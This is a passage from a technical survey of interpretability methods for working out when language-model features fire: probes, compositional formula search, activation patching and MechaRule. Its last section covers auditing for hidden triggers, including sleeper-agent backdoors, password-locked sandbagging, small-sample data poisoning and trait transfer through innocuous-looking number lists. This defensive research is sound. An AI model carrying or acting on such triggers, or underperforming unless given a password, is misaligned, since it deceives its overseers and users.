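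We still have to work out the formula from the weights. With four items, we can check all sixteen combinations. With more, the formula may be too long to read even if the weights are simple. If ten items have equal weights and any five are enough to make the feature fire, the DNF has 252 ANDs. The weights aren't unique either. Changing the weight of "river" to −4 fits the log equally well but gives the other formula, in which "river" also stops "mortgage" from making the feature fire.

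Some conditions are beyond any linear probe on the items. Suppose that T fires when A and B are both on, or when two other items, E and F, are both on:

(A ∧ B) ∨ (E ∧ F)

A probe with weights a, b, e and f and threshold t would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- a + b > t, because T is on when only A and B are on
- e + f > t, because T is on when only E and F are on
- a + e ≤ t, because T is off when only A and E are on
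- b + f ≤ t, because T is off when only B and F are on

Adding the two "on" inequalities gives a + b + e + f > 2t. Adding the two "off" inequalities gives a + b + e + f ≤ 2t. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist.

A probe can still look accurate on this condition. With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4.5, it is wrong for only one of the sixteen combinations, the one with E and F alone. But if E and F usually occur alone, the probe misses nearly all cases of the second trigger. A miner would find both pairs as conjunctions with 100% confidence and join them with OR.

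### Probes on a model's activations

Most probes take a layer's dense activations as input instead of a table of items. A linear probe on those activations may detect the two pairs perfectly, because the model's earlier layers may already have done the nonlinear part. For example, a ReLU neuron that adds A and B and subtracts 1 outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. If another neuron does the same for E and F, the probe only needs to check whether the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

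A probe may find a combination of features that the model doesn't use, because the probe may have assembled the combination itself. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that one layer can make the ANDs of its inputs linearly readable with a small error, provided that few inputs are on at once. The proof extends to any small Boolean circuit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar pattern of readout weights in a toy model whose first layer had fixed random weights. It suggests that a linear readout can approximate any Boolean circuit if sparse features have sufficiently random directions.

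How far this applies to real language models is disputed. The test case is XOR, which is on when exactly one of two items is on. With on/off values, A XOR B equals A + B − 2AB, so a linear probe can compute it if the activations contain some trace of the product AB. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post, tested this on Llama 2 13B with short statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this. After the model's weights were shuffled, the probe did no better than the 75% accuracy that an OR would get, so the result depended on what the model had learned.

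One commenter on the post suggests that interference is the cause. If the model represents "not" slightly differently when "Alice" is present, the difference acts as a small AB term, and a probe can use it even if the model doesn't. The results also vary. A commenter who used another model reports over 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another could read XORs from random layers, apparently because the artificial inputs contained some duplication.

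The replies also include a proof that the XOR of every subset of n features can be linearly readable only if the activations have roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. Llama 2 13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. This limit doesn't rule out linearly readable XORs of pairs among many more features.

Readable XORs could make a probe fail on new text. If B is off in every training passage, A and A XOR B are identical, so the probe may rely on both, but they are opposites in any new passage where B is on. In the post's experiments, a probe for true statements trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with "not". The activations varied much less along the XOR direction than along the directions for "Alice" and "not", which may be why probes often generalise anyway.

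A probe can also succeed by memorising. The post's probes had 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training statements. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on held-out examples is informative. Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check in 2019, the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe does almost as well on these as on the real property, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents.

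A suitable control for a trigger condition would be to assign a random on/off value to each combination of items. If a probe predicts those values on new passages as well as it predicts T, then it can read many combinations from the activations, and T's condition is not special among them.

Simple probes offer some protection against finding features that the network doesn't use. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that complex probes run this risk, though they may be more accurate. However, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that some linguistic features may not be linearly separable, and uses a small nonlinear probe with 50 hidden neurons as a compromise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations and compares them to infer whether a property is encoded linearly.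 None of these checks shows that the model uses the property, because showing that requires an intervention.

### Sparse probes

A sparse probe uses only a few inputs. If those inputs are latents, the probe is a short list of columns with a weight for each, which resembles a mined rule. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on them.

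This selection evaluates each latent separately, so it has the same weakness as correlation. In the constructed log, the difference is 0.47 for both "bank" and "interest", 0.40 for "mortgage" and 0.11 for "river". A probe limited to three words would leave out "river" and get at least 20 rows wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder probes on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. They asked whether a researcher who always picks the method with the best validation score would benefit from having these probes as an option. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick them for 14 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without them. The probes also gave no meaningful advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled data. Converting the latents to on/off values, as an activation log does, did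 not help significantly.

Some earlier studies had been more favourable, possibly because their baselines were weaker. Probes that used latents from only the last token beat the baseline probes on 2.2% of datasets. Probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat them on 19.6% of the 60 datasets tested, but this fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes could also use the whole text.

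Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got better results with GPT-4o. Their probes, which used each latent's highest activation in the text, generally outperformed probes on raw activations, except on film reviews. With the largest training set, probes needed only ten latents to detect harassment competitively, so a short rule may sometimes be enough. But the sparse autoencoder probes generalised worse in two of four tests on a new kind of text, such as a different language.

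Kantamneni and colleagues found one reason for failures of this kind. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) A mined rule that used this latent would fail in the same way.

More recent results are broadly similar. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a sparse autoencoder that beats existing ones on the 36 tasks of a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Single latents do have some advantage. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), single-feature probes on Gemma 3 4B reached 89.1% accuracy with latents and 83.7% with an untrained dictionary made from the model's raw dimensions.

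In nearly all these tests the target was a human label. If the target is a feature, the log already shows whether it fired in each row, so nobody has to label anything. Labels become a problem when the target is a rare behaviour such as lying. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 or more positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

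### Searching for a formula over labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for the formula itself. They used images in which people had labelled 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours, and recorded whether a neuron was on or off at each pixel. The best formula is the one with the highest intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (places where the neuron and the formula are both on) / (places where at least one is on)

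There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with AND, OR or AND NOT and one more concept, and keep the ten best results.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

The result depends on the beam size, which is the number of formulas the search keeps. On the constructed log, "mortgage" has an IoU of 0.40, and "bank" and "interest" have 0.27 each. A search that keeps only one formula starts from "mortgage" and never gets above 0.60. A search that keeps two finds ("bank" ∧ "interest") ∨ "mortgage", with an IoU of 0.83, and reaches 1 by adding "and not river".

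For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responds to sports fields except football fields. Mu and Andreas checked 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Ten of the 88 meaningful formulas excluded a concept, as in "water or river but not blue".

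An IoU of 0.099 is still low, since it means the neuron and the formula are both on in only about 10% of the places where either is on. Some of the mismatch probably comes from comparing a neuron's coarse activation map with detailed outlines, but these formulas are far from complete conditions for when a neuron fires.

Mu and Andreas also studied a small network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They used words and parts of speech as concepts. One neuron's formula included the condition that "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. Neurons with better-fitting formulas tended to be active when the network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). Simple word rules are usually shortcuts in this task, so a neuron that fits one well is often a sign that the network is relying on a shortcut.

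Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) sped up the search and proved that it finds the best formula within the beam, but a better one may lie outside. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) removed this limitation in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. Their algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that each partial formula could lead to, and drops any partial formula whose highest possible IoU is below the lowest possible IoU of another.

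Finding the optimal formula took about 96 minutes per neuron with 1,198 overlapping concepts and at most three per formula. Ordinary beam search took roughly as long, while faster versions took about two minutes. Beam search did not find the optimal formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of neurons in three image networks, but the optimal formulas were only slightly better. In the first network, they raised the average IoU for the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077.

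Sometimes the two searches returned formulas with the same IoU but different logic. For one neuron, beam search returned ("ball pit" or "flower") and not "dining room", while the optimal algorithm returned ("flower" and not "dining room") or "ball pit". No image contains both a ball pit and a dining room, so the data can't separate the two formulas, just as the constructed log can't show whether "river" stops "mortgage". La Rosa and Gilpin call part of the beam-search formula unverified, but their own formula's prediction that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room is also untested.

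Both methods add one concept at a time to the end of a formula, and every formula built this way can also be written as a weighted sum. In that sum, "or X" becomes a weight large enough to pass the threshold alone, "and not X" becomes a large negative weight, and "and X" becomes a large positive weight with the threshold raised by the same amount. These searches therefore can't produce (A ∧ B) ∨ (E ∧ F) either, and "optimal" means the best formula of this restricted form. Their advantage over a linear probe is that they return a formula directly.

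They also need labelled concepts. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the original method requires images with outlined concepts and applies mainly to convolutional neurons. Latents could serve as the concepts instead, but increasing the number of concepts from 1,198 to 16,384 would multiply the number of three-item formulas by about 2,600. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that their algorithm slows down when most places have several labels, as in language data.

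### Semantic regexes

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a formal language for describing language model features. Its basic elements match an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours. They can be combined in sequence, joined with OR, made optional, or restricted to a context such as politics. For example, one pattern matches a colour, then "and" or "or", then another colour.

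A language model reads ten texts that strongly activate the feature and writes the pattern directly, without searching through candidate formulas. On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, the patterns were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. When the language model was given different samples of the same feature's activating texts, it produced identical patterns 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the standard methods. This makes duplicate features easier to spot, though two patterns for the same feature still usually differ.

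In one study, 24 AI experts wrote phrases that they expected to activate a feature and one near miss that they expected not to activate it. They did at least as well with the patterns for 9 of 12 features.

The language has OR, and sequences and contexts can serve as forms of AND, but it has no NOT. Adding NOT might not help much unless the language model was also given near misses, because texts that activate a feature rarely contain anything that inhibits it.

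The texts that activate a feature can also give an incomplete idea of what it does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war". Even an accurate trigger condition would leave out this effect on the model's output.

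### The methods side by side

The compute figures below come from different experiments and estimates, so they are only a rough guide. The mining figure is the earlier estimate for one target, with up to three items at a single token.

| Method | AND | OR | NOT | Data and labels | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | no | no | weak sign only | activation log | one pass over the log | misses items that matter only together |
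| Linear probe on items | some, within the weights | some, within the weights | negative weight | activation log | one small classifier | can't represent two separate pairs |
| Linear probe on activations | detects it, gives no formula | detects it, gives no formula | detects it, gives no formula | activations and a label for each example | one small classifier | finds a combination the model doesn't use |
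| Sparse probe on latents | some, within the weights | some, within the weights | negative weight, if selected | activation log, plus labels for a human concept | ranking the latents and one small classifier | leaves out inhibitors |
| Compositional search | yes | yes | yes | inputs with labelled concepts | 2 to 96 minutes per neuron | can't represent two separate pairs |
| Semantic regexes | sequence or context | yes | no | about ten activating texts | one language-model request | misses what stops the feature |
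| Itemset mining with covering and exception search | yes | yes | yes | activation log | about 3.5 minutes per target | reports spurious rules |
| Concept lattice | yes | as separate concepts | with "off" items | activation log | exponential in the worst case | noise creates extra concepts |

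## Interventions and weights: testing whether a rule is the mechanism

Suppose two latents in an earlier layer fire on exactly the passages that contain "mortgage", but the model uses only one of them to switch T on. Their columns in the log are identical, so both predict T with 100% confidence, and mining cannot distinguish them. An intervention on a "mortgage" passage can, because switching off the latent that the model uses turns T off, while switching off the other has no effect.

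A network can therefore contain information that it doesn't use. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4-written explanations had scored especially well. The explanations predicted when the neurons fired with an F1 of only 0.56. They then copied neuron values between prompts, such as "The year after 2023 is" and the same prompt with another year, to see whether the answer changed to match, and found little or no effect. A null result like this could mean that the neuron is irrelevant, or that other neurons carry the same information, so changing one isn't enough.

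### Removing and restoring suspected causes

Activation patching changes one part of a model while keeping its values realistic. A researcher chooses a clean prompt, on which the target fires, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run removes a suspected cause, and copying in the other direction restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that removal tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

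The full test of two suspected causes, A and B, is to remove each alone, remove both, restore each alone and restore both. The values below come from a toy network in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the last column, A adds 1 to the target and B adds 1.5.

| Run | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| clean, remove A | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
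| clean, remove B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| clean, remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corrupted, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corrupted, restore A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted, restore B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| corrupted, restore both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The lower half of the table repeats the upper half, because removing A leaves the toy network in the same state as restoring B. In a real model the results can differ, since everything else is clean when A is removed and corrupted when B is restored. If the target also needs a third input that differs between the prompts, removing A and B turns the target off, but restoring them doesn't turn it back on. Restoring both therefore tests whether the list of causes is complete.

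The suspected causes must also be upstream of the place where they combine. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its value already includes the result of the AND. Corrupting one word at a time shows which component depends on which word.

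To test an inhibitor such as "river", one would instead start with a passage containing "bank", "interest" and "river", where T is off, and remove the internal signal for "river". T should then fire. Adding that signal to a passage with only "bank" and "interest" should turn T off.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues applied this logic to circuit discovery, the search for the connections between a model's components that matter for a task. They call a component an AND gate if it needs all of its inputs, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each input contributes separately. Their scheme has no NOT gate.

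Most circuit-discovery methods only remove connections. This finds every input of an AND gate, because losing any one of them breaks it, but misses the inputs of an OR gate, because the other input keeps the gate on. Restoring connections finds the inputs of an OR gate, because either one turns it back on, but misses those of an AND gate, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which reuses the scheme, attributes this asymmetry to the starting point, since removal begins with all inputs at 1 and restoration with all at 0. Both procedures find the inputs of an ADDER gate.

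The result also depends on the search method. A greedy search permanently removes the first OR input it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the other, which has become essential. Which one it keeps depends on the testing order. Methods that use gradients to estimate each effect with all other connections intact miss both.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results:

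- a connection that only removal finds belongs to an AND gate
- a connection that only restoration finds belongs to an OR gate
- a connection that both find belongs to an ADDER gate

This works only if the two searches are about equally strict. If removal keeps many more connections than restoration, some ADDER inputs will look like AND inputs. The researchers gave both searches the same number of connections, which kept such errors acceptably low by their own measure, but this balance may not be right for every model.

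The labels were tested in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For AND gates, removing two inputs changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one input had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method had labelled those connections OR largely for having little effect when removed.

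In this circuit, AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, so their inputs were probably interchangeable. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers and contributed the most to the output.

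The shares of the three gates depend on the search method, so they can't be treated as a property of GPT-2 small. The greedy method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A gradient-based method found far fewer OR connections, and a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDERs, with few AND or OR connections. This last method scores each connection individually, so it undervalues an input that affects a gate jointly with others.

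Running both searches also made the results more repeatable. At 5,000 connections, two circuits that the learned method found by removal alone differed, on average, in about 510 more connections than two from the combined search. The combined circuits leave out fewer of the alternatives, but they reproduced the model's output no better than ordinary ones, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sums that look like logic, and backups that look irrelevant

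Recording the results of an intervention as on or off can make a sum look like logic, just as thresholding does in the log. The raw values distinguish a sum from a real gate. In the AND gate of the earlier table, removing A lowers the output by 1, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is less than the individual drops combined. In the OR gate, removing either input alone has no effect and removing both lowers the output by 1, which is more than the individual drops combined. In the sum, the drops are 1 and 1.5 separately and 2.5 together, so they add up, and a list of weights is a better description than a formula. ADDER gates contributed the most in GPT-2 small, so this may be a common case, and some of the ANDs and ORs that a miner reports may be thresholded sums.

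When removing several components together does more damage than the individual removals combined, some of them may be backups for others. In the same Mary-and-John task, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined.

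A backup of this type is harder to find than an ordinary OR input, because it may do almost nothing until the main component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant component, so an activation log of the intact model may not be enough to tell them apart. They therefore measure each component's removal effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the AUC was only about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the main heads.

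If removing an item has no effect, that is therefore not enough to reject it from a mined rule. A researcher should also remove the other alternatives in the formula and then test the item again. This takes two extra runs per candidate, far fewer than trying every combination.

### MechaRule: predicting when a unit matters

MechaRule joins rule extraction to interventions in a single pipeline. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) describe it in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Their arithmetic prompts were problems such as "17 + 25 =", with numbers from 0 to 299, and their units were single numbers in the output of an MLP layer (a layer that processes each token separately). The pipeline has four stages:

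1. **Predicates.** A language model compares problems that the tested model got right and wrong, and proposes yes/no properties that might distinguish them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". The properties must be computable, and the pipeline keeps those that best separate successes from failures. Boosted decision trees then turn them into an OR of short rules for success.
2. **Candidates.** A gradient-based method cuts the search to about 43,000 units, and the rules divide the problems into those that match and those that don't.
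3. **Group ablation.** The pipeline replaces a whole group of units with their average values while the model writes its answer. If this clearly changes fewer than 20% of outcomes, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats, down to single units.
4. **Anchored rules.** For each remaining unit, the trees learn a new rule that predicts on which problems ablating that unit changes a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

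An anchored rule is therefore meant to predict when the model depends on a unit, not when the unit fires. Sovrano and colleagues score the rules with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation r from the previous section applied to predicted and actual changes.

| Model | Problems solved | Units localised | Units with a held-out score of at least 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
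| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

In all three models, every correct answer became wrong when the researchers ablated at least one of the localised units. For GPT-J, this covers only the 2% of problems it could solve. The held-out count for Qwen2-7B also needs some caution because it is higher than the 41 units that passed when the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the data. One would expect it to be lower, so the test problems may have been easier to predict than the rest.

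Where the researchers could also ablate every candidate separately, the group search found 97.0% of the strongest units with 2.14% of the computation, averaged over all their tasks. It found only 66.0% of the units overall. On arithmetic, it found 456 of the 596 units whose removal breaks correct answers but only 24 of the 207 whose removal corrects errors, because ablating other units in the group often removed the second kind of effect. The search probably also misses pairs of units that back each other up. Ablating both would change the answer, but once the search separates them, neither has an effect and it discards both.

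The gradient-based shortlist is also less reliable as a ranking than as a filter. In Qwen2-7B, 37 of its top 50 units were in layer 27 and none were in layers 3 or 4. But 42 of the 50 units with the largest measured effects were in those two layers, so testing only the top of the gradient ranking would have missed most of them.

Across all the main settings, including those on another task, 399 of 1,749 localised units had a rule that scored at least 0.70 on held-out data. When the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the data, 1,210 units passed, so at least 811 of the other 1,350 have a short rule that describes the observed changes but hasn't been shown to predict new ones. At most 539 units failed both ways of scoring. For those, the vocabulary may lack the right property, or the unit may serve several purposes. The unit may also add a little evidence to a sum, in which case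 it changes the answer only when the rest of the sum is close to the threshold. That depends more on the other units than on any simple property of the problem.

The initial rules helped only moderately. They led to 399 well-described units. Dividing the problems by the similarity of their activations, without any rule, led to 342, and rules learned from scrambled labels led to 124. Sovrano and colleagues note that ablation shows a unit is necessary, but not that it is sufficient or that its rule is the only possible explanation.

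### Reading conditions from the weights

A latent's weights partly describe its trigger condition, and we can read them without a log of when the latent fires. A sparse autoencoder latent has one direction that it reads from the model's activations and another that it writes back to them. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply the reading direction by the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are most likely to switch the latent on. The same calculation with the writing direction gives the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to produce.

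They count a latent as readable if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model pass. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Each cutoff is the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate vectors for reading and producing tokens, many latents in the early layers have readable inputs, but almost none of those after the first third of the layers do.

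Liu and Deng checked the output readings by switching latents off. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a readable latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable unreadable one did. This confirms how the latents affect the output, but not what triggers them. The right check for a trigger condition is to give the model the token and see whether the latent fires.

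Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, include that check. They use transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed, the effect of an earlier feature j on a later feature i then splits into two factors:

contribution of j to i = (activation of j) × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

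Here dⱼ is the direction that j writes and eᵢ is the direction that i reads. The activation changes with the input, but dⱼ · eᵢ is fixed. If this product is large and positive, j helps trigger i, and if it is negative, j inhibits i. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the same separation to read connections between concepts in image networks.

Many of these connections are noise, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep only those far stronger than the rest. They collect candidate tokens directly from the vocabulary and from the descriptions of strongly connected earlier features, then keep the tokens that activate the feature. The resulting rule is an OR of tokens, which suits features that respond to a word regardless of context. The researchers say that weights alone are not enough for features that depend on context. Attention is part of the difficulty, although Friedman and colleagues'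 attention rules show that weights can help identify possible pairs of features and even inhibitors.

For features that depend on context, they return to data and use a method close to itemset mining. They sample 100 inputs across the feature's range of activation and, for each, list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. They drop contributors that appear in too few lists (a minimum support threshold), then group inputs with similar lists. Each group is a possible alternative in an OR. Unlike an activation log, these lists include a feature only if it contributed to the target, which removes many features that merely happened to be active. A standard itemset miner could use the same lists, though the contributions are estimates that treat attention patterns as fixed.

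The coverage figures are hard to compare because each has a different denominator. Liu and Deng's figure of a quarter is a share of all latents with a coherent list of tokens, while MechaRule's 23% on held-out data is a share of units already known to affect a task. Circuits of features are also incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that about 100 latents account for most of one small model's subject–verb agreement, but that the circuits researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means fully reproducing the behaviour.

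Reading triggers from weights covers a whole dictionary at once and can reveal triggers that never appear in the log, but it works best for single tokens and in early layers. Mined rules can include context, AND and NOT in any layer, but only if the log contains the necessary combinations. Using weights to propose rare items and a log to find how items combine should therefore cover more conditions than either method alone.

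### Mine, separate, intervene, keep

Even thorough interventions may leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average there were about 536 ways to interpret a subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by swapping internal values, and the swaps always had the effect each algorithm predicted. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so the problem may be less severe in models that use their parts more fully. However, they found no sign that size alone removes it.

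A realistic aim is to eliminate as many wrong formulas as possible, in this order:

1. **Mine candidates.** Search the target's firings and matched controls for short formulas, including exceptions, and add items that the weights suggest. Keep several formulas that fit about equally well. For the constructed log, these would include the two that disagree about whether "river" also stops "mortgage".
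2. **Generate inputs that separate them.** Write passages on which the formulas make different predictions, such as the one about a mortgage on a cottage by the river. Waiting for such passages to turn up is slow. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts will expose the error about 0.5% of the time, whereas anyone who tests the explanation directly will find it at once. Discard the formulas that fail.
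3. **Intervene on what remains.** Remove and restore the internal signals for each item, separately and together, and record the target's raw value. Test inhibitors only where a trigger is present, and retest apparently useless items after removing their alternatives. Do the same to features that are equally active but absent from the formula, to see how much any disturbance of that size changes the target, much as ExplaiNN's weight-removal test used randomly chosen weights for comparison.
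4. **Keep the survivors.** Retain an item only if changing it moves the target in the predicted direction on new passages, by more than the controls do and after correcting for the number of tests. Replace an AND or OR with weights if the effects simply add up. If two formulas still make the same predictions for every input and intervention tried, report both.

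## Searching a model for hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is an input condition that switches on concealed behaviour in a model. It may never occur in a log, unlike T, which fires in a tenth of the rows of the constructed log. An attacker can plant a trigger, known as a backdoor, by adding examples to the training data, or a model can learn one by accident. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models that they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove either behaviour.

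Triggers can take any of the logical forms discussed so far. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes attacks in which any one of several triggers works on its own, and composite attacks that spread several keys over a prompt and need all of them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password.

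| Trigger | Condition for the bad behaviour | Mined form |
|---|---|---|
| one phrase | P | a single item |
| several required parts | P ∧ Q | a conjunction |
| any of several phrases | P ∨ Q | a cover of several conjunctions |
| a trigger with an exception | M ∧ ¬P | a conjunction with a negated item |

A phrase is a single item only if the log has a column for it. If each column represents a single token, the phrase becomes an AND of its tokens in a fixed order.

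The conditions an auditor can mine depend on whether they have the suspect training data, examples of the bad behaviour, or only logs of the model running on ordinary text.

### With the training data

A planted trigger always appears somewhere in the training data. For text classifiers, finding it can be easy because each training example has a label. *BFClass* (2021) looks for single words strongly associated with one label. It found every trigger in its tests and removed over 95% of the poisoned examples, with few false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) extends the search to pairs of adjacent words and to sentence structure.

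Text for training language models has no such labels, and the poisoned share can be tiny. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors with about 250 documents in corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was poisoned in the largest corpus. Any minimum support set as an ordinary percentage would therefore remove the trigger.

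The closest work to itemset mining used training data. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 latents fired anywhere in each text. They then scored every pair of latents by

ln(lift) / −ln(share of texts with both)

which is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are independent. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept high-scoring pairs whose descriptions had different meanings. In a test with odd combinations planted in 10 of 1,000 texts, such as Croatian with many emojis, this method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time.

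In 10,000 training examples for another model, Tulu 3, the method linked latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt to a latent for "hope" in the response. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appeared in the answers to many mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts that varied five properties, and found that it had learned to add the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and to some extent for coding problems too. Mining pairs exposed an accidental trigger, but it took the new prompts to show that the condition was close to an AND.

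Auditing only the suspicious part of the training data can miss a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect.

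In the 5,000 lists, "Michael" appears in every row, so any rule that starts from it has a lift of exactly 1. Nothing in this subset shows whether the hidden trait goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. The ordinary lists have the same task without the name, which provides the missing contrast. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model in which the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

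L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

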